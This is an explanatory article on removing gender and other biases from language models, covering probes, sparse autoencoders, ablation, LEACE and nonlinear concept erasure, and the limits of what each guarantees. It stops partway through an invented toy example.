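# Debiasing Language Models Through Data-Derived Features or Through the Model's Own Computation

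## What does it mean to remove a bias from a language model?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns these probabilities from very large collections of human writing, and picks up the stereotypes in that writing too. Debiasing means changing a model so that attributes such as gender or race stop influencing its answers where they shouldn't. Some researchers rebalance the training text or retrain the model. Others look inside the trained model for whatever carries the bias, then remove or alter it.

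### Two prompts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a language model predicts the next word after "The nurse said that". The model gives "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%, although nothing in the sentence settles the nurse's gender. The paper measures the bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. The result is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, whereas an unbiased model would score 1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio of "he" to "she" to about 13.

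*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports that a small model with 67 million parameters gave "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". A princess is female by definition, so this prediction is not a stereotype. Changing the model to predict "his" half the time would only make it worse at English.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates stereotypical gender from factual gender. Stereotypical gender is gender that people guess from a social association, as with "nurse" or "pilot", and it can vary between periods and cultures. Factual gender is part of a noun's meaning, as with "princess", "uncle" or "widow". A good debiasing method would change the model's behaviour on the nurse prompt but not on the princess prompt. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) likewise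 aims for balanced pronoun probabilities after "The salesperson laughed because" and a high probability for the male pronoun after "The king laughed because".

Even for stereotypes, it is not obvious what an unbiased model should output. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compare a model's guesses about the gender and race of people in various professions with an even split, but compare its guesses about their education with US labour statistics. Whether a model counts as biased depends on which standard researchers choose. Most of this research also treats gender as binary, which Vig and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming of the datasets.

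### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Text enters as words or pieces of words, and at each position the model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. That list, at one layer and one word position, is called an activation. The model's weights are large matrices of numbers that are set during training and, unlike activations, don't change with the input text.

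A layer does its work in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other word positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms the list at each position separately. Each block adds its output to what was already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

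Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. In "The princess lost", the model predicts the next word at the position of "lost". Only attention moves information between positions, so attention must carry any information about the princess being female from "princess" to "lost".

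### Reading an attribute, and switching parts off

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. To build one for gender, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. The model stays frozen. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The sum has one weight for each number, so the weights define a direction in activation space. If v is a direction of length 1 and x is an activation, then v·x measures how far x points along v, and x − (v·x)v is x without that component.

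Directions can also come from data without labels. On the usual account, which Zhang and colleagues follow, a network represents more features than it has neurons (the entries in the feed-forward block's inner list), so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train to untangle this. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

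a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which grows with the gap between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the entries in a and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each entry of a is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in W_dec. Ideally, a latent is active on something recognisable, such as female names. The reconstruction is never perfect, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference x − x̂ in its analyses as an error term. The training objective does not depend on what later layers do with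 x.

So a probe or an SAE can find a trace of gender in a model that makes no use of it. To learn whether the model does use it, a researcher has to interfere. Ablation means switching off a part of the model, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing what changes. The indirect effect puts a number on the change. In Shan and Mueller's version, for a latent f and an answer y, it is

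IE(f) = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0))

The first logarithm comes from an ordinary run of the model. For the second, the researcher sets f to zero, which is what "do" stands for, and leaves the input text unchanged. If zeroing a latent cut the probability of "she" from 22.4% to 11.2%, its indirect effect would be log 2, or about 0.69. A latent that had no effect on that probability would score 0, and one that had been lowering it would score below 0. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same latent has the opposite sign in their work. Instead of zeroing, Vig and colleagues keep "nurse" in the text and give one internal part of the model the value it would have had if the text had contained "man".

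The term "indirect effect" comes from causal inference. A drug may give people headaches, for which they take aspirin. If the aspirin then affects their health, that is an indirect effect of the drug. In a language model, the intermediate step is a neuron or a latent instead of the aspirin. Testing thousands of them one at a time is slow, so researchers usually use gradients to estimate the indirect effects. Such an estimate is called an attribution.

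### Three claims that people confuse

With these tools in hand, "the bias is gone" can mean any of the following:

- Unreadable: no probe of a stated kind can read the attribute from the activations.
- Unused: the model does not use the attribute for the task in question.
- Equal answers: the model's answers no longer differ between groups.

Each of the three can hold while the other two fail, as a toy model shows. The model scores job applications, and its activation contains a number e for years of experience and a number g that is 1 for women and 0 for men.

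Suppose the score equals e. The model does not use gender, since changing g does not change the score. But a probe can read g without error, and if the men in the pool average eight years of experience and the women six, the men will still score two points higher on average.

Now let the score be e − 2g, and let the women average ten years and the men eight. Both groups then average eight points, so an audit that compared only the averages would pass this model. But the model still subtracts two points from every woman's score, and any probe can still find g, so only the claim of equal answers holds.

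In the remaining case, g is replaced with two numbers, p and q, each 1 or −1. They have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, all four combinations are equally common, and both groups have the same distribution of experience. If p and q are plotted against each other, women occupy two opposite corners of a square and men the other two, so a linear probe that outputs a probability can do no better than predicting 50% for everyone. A later layer can still multiply p by q, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and subtract two points from the score whenever the product is 1. The model then uses gender to score women lower, even though linear probes can't detect it.

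The square comes from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). Activations like these have linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. This depends on how the probe is scored. If the score is accuracy, a line that cuts off one corner gets three of the four corners right. The example also depends on the restriction to linear probes. If no function at all could recover gender from anything the later layers receive, which is a far stronger condition than linear guardedness, then no later layer could use gender and the answers could not depend on it.

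In real models too, a property can be easy to read even if the model makes little use of it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text around them. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. The paper then removed the directions that such probes relied on, one after another, until no probe did better than always giving that answer. BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. When coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) were removed in the same way, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six grammatical and naming properties tested, how easily a probe could read a property had no clear relation to how much removing it reduced accuracy.

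Some of those results are weaker than they look. To remove grammatical dependency labels, the researchers had to remove 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of that drop would have happened anyway. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), compared the original removal method with two more precise ones. Random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of three cases with the original method, but never with the newer ones. The finding about phrase boundaries does not have this problem, because the targeted removal there did no harm.

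Elazar and colleagues also assumed that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find. The square of corners, which two of them published two years later, is a counterexample when the probe is linear.

Researchers disagree about whether models with less bias in their internal representations (intrinsic bias) also give less biased answers (extrinsic bias). In 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across settings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites that result when warning that an internal bias score can change while behaviour does not. But much of the early evidence concerned static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites newer work that found stronger links when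 people adapt a model by prompting it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that biases in a pre-trained model can carry over to the tasks people then give it. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that a measure of change in the representations tracked behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks studied. An internal measurement is therefore some evidence about a model's answers, but its strength varies with the setting, so researchers still have to check the answers directly.

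### Two families of methods, and what a certificate has to state

Data-derived methods use the statistics of activations on a dataset to find a direction or a latent that correlates with gender, then remove it. For linear directions, the result is mathematically guaranteed, which is a large part of these methods' appeal. Computation-tracking methods pick out parts of the model by their role in producing its output. They measure or estimate indirect effects, trace circuits (subsets of parts and connections that carry out one task), or split the weight matrices into simple pieces and identify which pieces an answer needs. On the princess prompt, Braun and colleagues traced one route that carries something like femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and another that responds to the verb and raises the odds of a pronoun like "her".

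Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a company post about the princess work, objects to SAEs because they decode a model's activations, which are the inputs and outputs of its computations, rather than the model itself. Zhang and colleagues criticize the computation-based methods, noting that causal tests typically need a separate run of the model for every intervention, and that the circuit researchers find depends on the sentences and the measure they use. The two families of methods also overlap. Shan and Mueller switch off SAE latents, which are data-derived, and choose them either by their correlation with a demographic group or by attribution. Which way of choosing worked better depended on the bias.

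The two families provide evidence about different claims. Erasing a direction bears most directly on whether gender can be read from the model's representations, while measuring an indirect effect bears most directly on whether the model uses gender. Turning either kind of evidence into a guarantee takes care, because the guarantee must state what the method removed, which readers or interventions the removal holds against, and on which inputs.

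Ravfogel and colleagues come close to this in their definition of guardedness, which specifies an attribute, a family of classifiers and a distribution of data. They also define a version for a finite dataset, and leave open how far a result on the dataset extends beyond it. A result may also not extend to other interventions. Braun and colleagues found a handful of pieces that were enough to produce "her" on the princess prompt when all the others were switched off together, but this account failed when they searched for the most damaging combination of pieces to switch off. Results may also change with the inputs. Elazar and colleagues repeated their phrase-boundary test with the words masked, as they are in BERT's training. Removing phrase-boundary information, which had been harmless without masking, now reduced accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. These losses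 were small, but larger than those from removing random directions.

A complete certificate might then state that, on short biographies from the same source as a given dataset, a method has removed binary gender from the layer 12 activations at the last word position, so that no linear probe can recover it. Others could verify or refute that claim, but it would not cover which pronoun the model produces after "The nurse said that".

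## What does erasing a concept from the activations guarantee?

Concept erasure changes activations so that a stated class of probes can no longer predict an attribute from them. Researchers can prove in a few lines that erasure works for linear probes, but they can also give a short example in which a nonlinear probe still recovers gender perfectly.

### From a gender direction to a formula

The earliest methods worked on word embeddings. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) recounts how Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 took ten pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she", subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and found the main direction the differences shared. They then set the component along that direction to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, which includes "nurse" but not "queen".

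Removing one direction rarely removes everything a probe can use, so in their tests on BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed one probe's direction after another. This method is called iterative null-space projection (INLP). In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT. This removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, but a probe could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

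Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), took out 17. It needs no rounds of training, only averages and covariances from a labelled sample:

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation. The matrix A rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that varies together with the attribute, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x.

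For an attribute with two values the formula gets simpler. Let d be the average activation for women minus the average for men, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse,

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

So LEACE moves each activation along d, and the fraction determines how far. With equal numbers of women and men, the average activation for women is μ + d/2. Its fraction is 1/2, so LEACE moves it to μ, and the average for men moves to μ as well.

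Many other maps would also make the two averages equal. If a map multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant, the matrix only has to send d to zero, which leaves a choice about what it does to other directions. Earlier methods projected orthogonally to the directions they removed. LEACE instead uses the map of this kind that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

### Why equal averages defeat every linear probe

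The theorem behind LEACE says that activations have linear guardedness if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear probe computes b + Bx, where b and B are numbers it has learned, and a loss function scores this prediction against the true label Z. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes the log loss that researchers normally use to train probes. For a convex loss, the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. This is Jensen's inequality, and it does most of the work in the proof:

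E[L(b + Bx, Z)] = E_Z[ E[L(b + Bx, Z) | Z] ]

≥ E_Z[ L(b + B·E[x | Z], Z) ]

= E_Z[ L(b + Bμ, Z) ]

The first line splits the average loss into an average within each group, then an average over groups. The second applies Jensen's inequality within each group, replacing every activation with its group's average. The third uses the assumption that all these averages equal μ. The result is the loss of a probe that always outputs b + Bμ. Every linear probe therefore has an average loss at least as high as that of some constant guess.

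Conversely, if two groups have different averages, a probe trained with log loss can beat the best constant guess. When the probe makes that guess with all the weights in B at zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(x, Z). This is nonzero when the averages differ, so some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

LEACE's guarantee covers all linear probes, including those nobody has trained, whereas after INLP researchers know only that the latest probe failed. But the averages are equal only on the data used to fit LEACE and will differ slightly on new text.

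### An example in which nothing gets erased

Imagine a set of biographies in which 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Let W be 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose a model stores the single number

x = W − 0.6Z

| Person | Value of x | Share of own gender |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.4 | 80% |
| Woman in another job | −0.6 | 20% |
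| Male nurse | 1 | 20% |
| Man in another job | 0 | 80% |

The average of x is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2 for women and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for men. Because the averages are equal, x already has linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing. But each of the four values occurs for only one gender, so anyone who knows the table can determine gender from x without error.

As in the square of corners example, a probe can still beat chance on accuracy. A probe that labels everyone above 0.2 a woman is right 80% of the time, as often as guessing gender from occupation. The theorem does not cover accuracy because it is not a convex loss.

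A transformer can go further, because its feed-forward blocks are nonlinear. Two units that replace negative inputs with zero are enough:

h = (25/6)·max(0, x) − (25/6)·max(0, x − 0.4) − (5/3)·x

This equals 1 for both kinds of women and 0 for both kinds of men. The feed-forward block can compute the first two terms, and the residual stream carries x forward for the third. A linear probe one layer later could then read gender perfectly. So a guarantee that no linear probe can find gender at layer 12 does not cover layer 13 or what the model does with gender in between.

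LEACE itself can produce the number x. Suppose the original activation held W and Z as two separate numbers. The difference between the average woman and the average man is then d = (0.6, 1). If LEACE erases gender from this pair, the second number becomes a constant and the first becomes W − 0.6Z plus a constant. The erasure therefore turns a number that recorded only occupation into one that identifies gender.

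Belrose and colleagues offer a partial answer called concept scrubbing. They apply LEACE at the first layer, run the altered activations through that layer, fit LEACE again on the result, and repeat this through the last layer. Each new fit removes any linear trace of the concept that the previous layer rebuilt, but the guarantee does not cover the nonlinear steps inside each layer. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, raised its error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The researchers did not scrub gender in this way, and they called for tests on narrower concepts that also measure behaviour.

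### What classifiers do with erased activations

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last layer, using short biographies labelled with a profession and a binary gender. Linear probes then predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the activations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, the researchers compared how often the classifier correctly identified, for example, female and male nurses. The typical gap across professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158.

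The theorem does not rule this out, because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, whereas this gap compares women and men within the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that a classifier choosing among many professions, even a linear one, can leak a binary attribute that no linear classifier can recover from the activations. A second classifier can recover the attribute from the first one's output probabilities. For tasks with only two answers, the researchers bounded the leak.

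The guarantee also doesn't protect other information. LEACE makes the smallest change that equalises the averages, but if gender shares a direction with useful information, that information is damaged too. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Two of the features, A and B, lay at opposite ends of the same axis. Erasing B with LEACE reduced a detector for B to chance level but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.020 to 0.044. More generally, if the directions for A and B have cosine similarity ρ, a linear map that deletes B and leaves A intact must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9. If the two directions lie on one line, no such map exists.

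### Erasing gender overall or within each occupation

In the biography example, averaging over occupations hid the difference between women and men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in general. It distinguishes what a task label already reveals about an attribute (knowing that someone is a nurse makes it more likely that the person is a woman) from what the activation reveals beyond that. LEACE ignores this distinction. An alternative, which the paper calls task-conditional guardedness, is to require equal averages within each value of the task label, so that women and men in the same occupation have the same average activation.

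They prove that a useful activation usually cannot have both kinds. Let q be the share of nurses. Let c₁ be the covariance between activation and gender among nurses, and c₀ the same among everyone else. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of these two groups, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of women in them. Then

Cov(x, Z) = q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)·(m₁ − m₀)·(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Overall guardedness makes the left side zero, and task-conditional guardedness makes c₁ and c₀ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. Then either nurses and non-nurses have the same average activation, in which case a linear probe can't read occupation, or the two groups have the same share of women. So when occupation and gender are correlated, both kinds of guardedness can't hold while occupation stays linearly readable. In the example, with equally many women and men, c₁ and c₀ are both −0.096 and the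 last term is +0.096, so they cancel and LEACE removes nothing.

He and colleagues' remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the same formula with a different target. It removes at most two directions, those of c₁ and c₀, and leaves the link between task and attribute intact. Fitting it requires both task and attribute labels, but the result is a fixed map that can be applied without labels. Applied to the pair (W, Z) in the example, it leaves W unchanged and replaces the number that recorded gender with 0.8 for every nurse and 0.2 for everyone else. An observer can then learn nothing about a person's gender beyond what the occupation suggests.

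Their tests used images. The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without. The table gives results for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

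| What the probe detects | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

With TC-LEACE, linear probes recovered most of the diagnostic information they had lost under LEACE, and the tube was hidden about as well. Neither method hid it very well, because the probes in the last row could be nonlinear and neither method guards against those. On photographs of celebrities, with 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, attackers kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their advantage within task groups after LEACE. TC-LEACE helped there only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and its benefit over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple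 tests.

The study didn't test a language model, though its proof applies to any list of numbers. Whether TC-LEACE suits language depends on the bias. A company that screens job applications may want occupation to stay readable and gender to add nothing to it. But after "The nurse said that", the association between nurses and women is the stereotype itself, and TC-LEACE with occupation as the task would keep it by design.

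### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the theorem about averages to more powerful probes in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They prove that no quadratic probe beats a constant guess if the groups have equal averages and equal covariances. For cubic probes, the third moments must match too, and so on for higher degrees. In the biography example, the variance of x is already 0.16 for both women and men, so quadratic erasure would also leave x unchanged. The lowest-degree probe that beats the constant guess there is cubic.

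Quirke and Belrose derived a quadratic version of LEACE, called QLEACE, used it to erase class labels from pictures, and trained image classifiers on the results. The edited pictures were usually harder for simple networks to learn from than the originals. More advanced networks learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their error dropped sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, and the differences between the transformations are a clue to the class. A variant with one transformation for all classes avoided backfiring but left some quadratic information behind, and sometimes made learning easier than LEACE did. Ordinary LEACE consistently slowed learning. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with every known form of quadratic erasure.

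Other researchers try to make the erased representation statistically independent of the attribute instead of matching individual moments. No probe of any kind could then recover the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) looks for a projection that gives the groups matching distributions. The projection almost fully erased gender from a set of word embeddings, but only when it kept few dimensions. When it kept more, strong linear signals of gender remained.

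*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Earlier methods mapped activations into a space of nonlinear features and did linear erasure there, which stops only linear probes in that space. Obliviator instead trains a series of small networks to lower the HSIC between the representation and the attribute while keeping it high between the representation and the information worth preserving.

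Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets in which dialect stands in for race. After the best earlier method, nonlinear probes on a fine-tuned BERT still beat chance by 12 to 14 percentage points. After Obliviator, they fell to about chance. On the tweets, erasure removed little of the useful information when Obliviator had labels for the task. It removed much more on the biographies. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a later comparison in which probes for gender were near chance. Classifiers could then predict professions from Obliviator's BERT representations about 61% of the time if Obliviator had used profession labels, and 56% if it hadn't. Newer models lost less information, and supervised erasure caused only a mild loss on one from DeepSeek. The loss grew when the sample was unbalanced,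 for instance when one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

Akbari and colleagues infer from the DeepSeek result that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. That can only be partly right, because any classifier that uses a representation independent of gender will label the same share of women and men as nurses. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and there are equally many of each, the classifier must mislabel at least 30% of people on average, however good the model is. He and colleagues also prove that a representation that is independent of gender but still informative about occupation must give anyone who knows a person's occupation additional information about that person's gender.

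Simai and colleagues' method loses less information. An encoder turns an activation x into an erased representation R, and a decoder rebuilds x from R and the person's gender Z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between R and Z, as measured by HSIC. Because the decoder receives gender separately, R doesn't have to encode it. The erased BERT representations predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance, but still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy, even though the method uses no profession labels.

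Their guarantee assumes that gender Z and everything else about the text, U, together produce x, and that different combinations always give different activations. It also assumes that U is independent of Z, that the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, and that R is independent of Z in the whole population as well as in the sample. Writing H for entropy, the amount of information in a variable, and I for the information that two variables share, they then obtain

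I(x; R) = H(R) = H(R | Z) = H(x | Z) = H(U)

The first step holds because x determines R, the second because R is independent of gender, and the third because x and R determine each other once gender is known. So R keeps all the information in x except gender, and no representation computed from x that is independent of gender could keep more.

The assumption about U is hard to meet in language, since U would include a person's occupation. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible if U itself gives away gender, and report that small departures from independence did only a little damage in a simulation. Their theorem also assumes that training succeeds completely, and doesn't show that it will. For a real model, the evidence of erasure is still that the probes people tried have failed, as with Obliviator. Belrose and colleagues conjecture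 that nothing much better is possible in general. Information about gender could in principle be encrypted in the activations, and they doubt that anyone could hide it from every conceivable probe without destroying the other information there, unless they knew in detail how the data arose.

LEACE returns an altered activation that the rest of the language model can still use. Obliviator and the encoder of Simai and colleagues instead produce new representations, which the erasure experiments feed to separate classifiers. These experiments therefore show what such a classifier can learn about gender, but not what the language model would write.

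### Hidden or removed?

Doubts about erasure predate LEACE. Gonen and Goldberg tested word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They selected the 1,000 words that had been most biased before the removal, half towards each gender. A standard clustering algorithm, without labels, sorted these words into two groups that matched their former bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the former bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to words like "she" than to words like "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

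This is unsurprising in hindsight, because the 2016 method removed a direction found from pairs like "he" and "she". That did not guarantee that female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped words would have the same average embedding, so even a linear probe may still have been able to tell them apart. LEACE, fitted on those words with labels for their bias, would have made the averages equal but left the nonlinear differences between the two groups.

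Gonen and Goldberg edited representations and found bias left in them. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods that instead train a model to give less biased answers and let its representations change as a result. The biases were dataset shortcuts, unrelated to gender or race. In one task, for example, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and models tend to predict that it does when the two share the same words. Debiasing methods discourage this by giving less weight in training to examples that a weak model can solve with the shortcut.

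On test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, an ordinary BERT model was 38.9% accurate and the best debiased model was 75.3% accurate. But a linear probe could also detect more accurately from the debiased model's activations whether two sentences shared their words, with accuracy rising from 88.8% to 93.6%. A measure that also accounts for how much data the probe needs rose from 3.2 to 4.8, where higher means easier to read. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, models with less biased answers tended to have bias that was easier to read from their activations, though each correlation rests on only six to eight models and some are weak. The paper adds that more readable bias is not necessarily harmful. A model may, for instance, need to recognise a shortcut to discount it.

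*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) later returned to social bias, comparing models trained with and without gender debiasing. Some models showed little bias in their answers even though a probe could still read gender easily. The paper calls such debiasing superficial because retraining the final classification layer brought the bias back. How easily a probe could read gender also tracked bias in the answers better than an older internal measure based on associations between words. So for gender, unlike for the shortcuts that Mendelson and Belinkov studied, a probe's success was a useful warning of bias.

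Samanta and colleagues reproduced this kind of recovery in their small networks, where they could follow every step. They trained 100 networks to stop reporting feature B while keeping the part that encodes the input fixed. The detector's score for B fell to 0.505, about chance level, but restoring only the constant added to B's output raised it to 0.815. The signal for B had remained just below the threshold at which the output switches on. When the encoder could also change at the same rate, restoring the constant no longer worked, and a linear probe's score on the encoded input fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes still detected traces of B.

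Making an attribute harder to read from a model's activations can also make its answers more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares language models before and after alignment, the training that makes them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It uses prompts in which "black" and "white" could refer to race or to colour, and a method that turns activations into plain-language descriptions. The aligned model's activations produced 74.4% fewer descriptions that mentioned race, but its answers were more biased. *Aligned but Blind* suggests that a model is less likely to activate its learned safeguards when it does not represent race as relevant to the prompt.

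## Why might a feature found in the activations not be one the model uses?

To erase gender, LEACE needs texts labeled by whether they are about women. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its latents without labels, and a researcher then looks for those that correlate with gender and switches them off. Switching them off works as intended only if the model's later layers split up the activations the way the SAE does. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that they probably don't.

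Chughtai and Bushnaq, who wrote the post at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are those that describe the activations at one layer most compactly. Features of the model are the ones its computations are organised around. To define these more precisely, they imagine the whole model as a graph, with a point for every feature and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are those that make this graph simplest.

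Their argument covers every method that analyzes one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, the study of single neurons, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They give four cases in which such a method would go wrong.

### Patterns that the model ignores or divides up differently

Suppose a model receives two numbers, and in all the available data the pairs lie on a complicated curve. The model never learned this and treats the numbers as independent. Because the model computes its activations from the data, the curve still shows up in them, and an SAE will find it. Human writing contains far more relationships of this kind than a finite model can use. A relationship involving gender can be one of them, as in the earlier toy model that scored applications by experience alone.

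The model can also use the pattern but divide it up differently from the SAE. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the later layers read only 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely on the few stretches that matter for the task. Most of the 500 latents would match none of the 100 directions, and the activations don't show which stretches matter.

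The third case concerns by-products of a calculation. A feed-forward block receives a number x and has to output x². It has ten neurons, each of which computes max(0, ax + b) with its own a and b, and it outputs a weighted sum of their values:

y = w·h

Here h is the list of ten neuron values and w is the list of ten weights. The rest of the model receives only y, so w is the only direction in the ten-dimensional space of h that matters. The other nine dimensions exist because the block needs several neurons to approximate a curve. Nothing in training an SAE on h favors the direction w.

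A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features in a block's activations that the later layers don't use. Suppose a block uses two neurons to compute |x|, the size of x without its sign, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). An SAE trained on the two neurons would use one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Both latents are easy to interpret, and together they reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the later layers receive only |x|, which neither latent represents.

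A reader of the post pointed out that gradients would reveal the right direction in the x² example, because y = w·h and so the gradient of y with respect to h is w. But the gradient depends on what happens after h, so a researcher who uses it is no longer looking at the activations in isolation. The problem is also much harder to spot in a real model. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a block with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions at once, each spread over ten neurons. The latents of an SAE might then look almost meaningful but still interact with the next layer in ways nobody can make sense of.

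### From coloured shapes to gender and occupation

An SAE can also learn combinations of features that the model uses separately. For example, a model might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, with later layers that read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could use one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two are active for every object, or one for each combination, so that only one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training rewards sparsity, so the SAE learns the combinations.

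The same could happen with gender and occupation. The following example is invented to illustrate the point, and is not a finding about any real model. A model scores applicants for a nursing job, all of whom are nurses or engineers. Let G be 1 for women and −1 for men, let N be 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, and let u and v be two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The activation and the score are

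x = G·u + N·v

score = 3N − G

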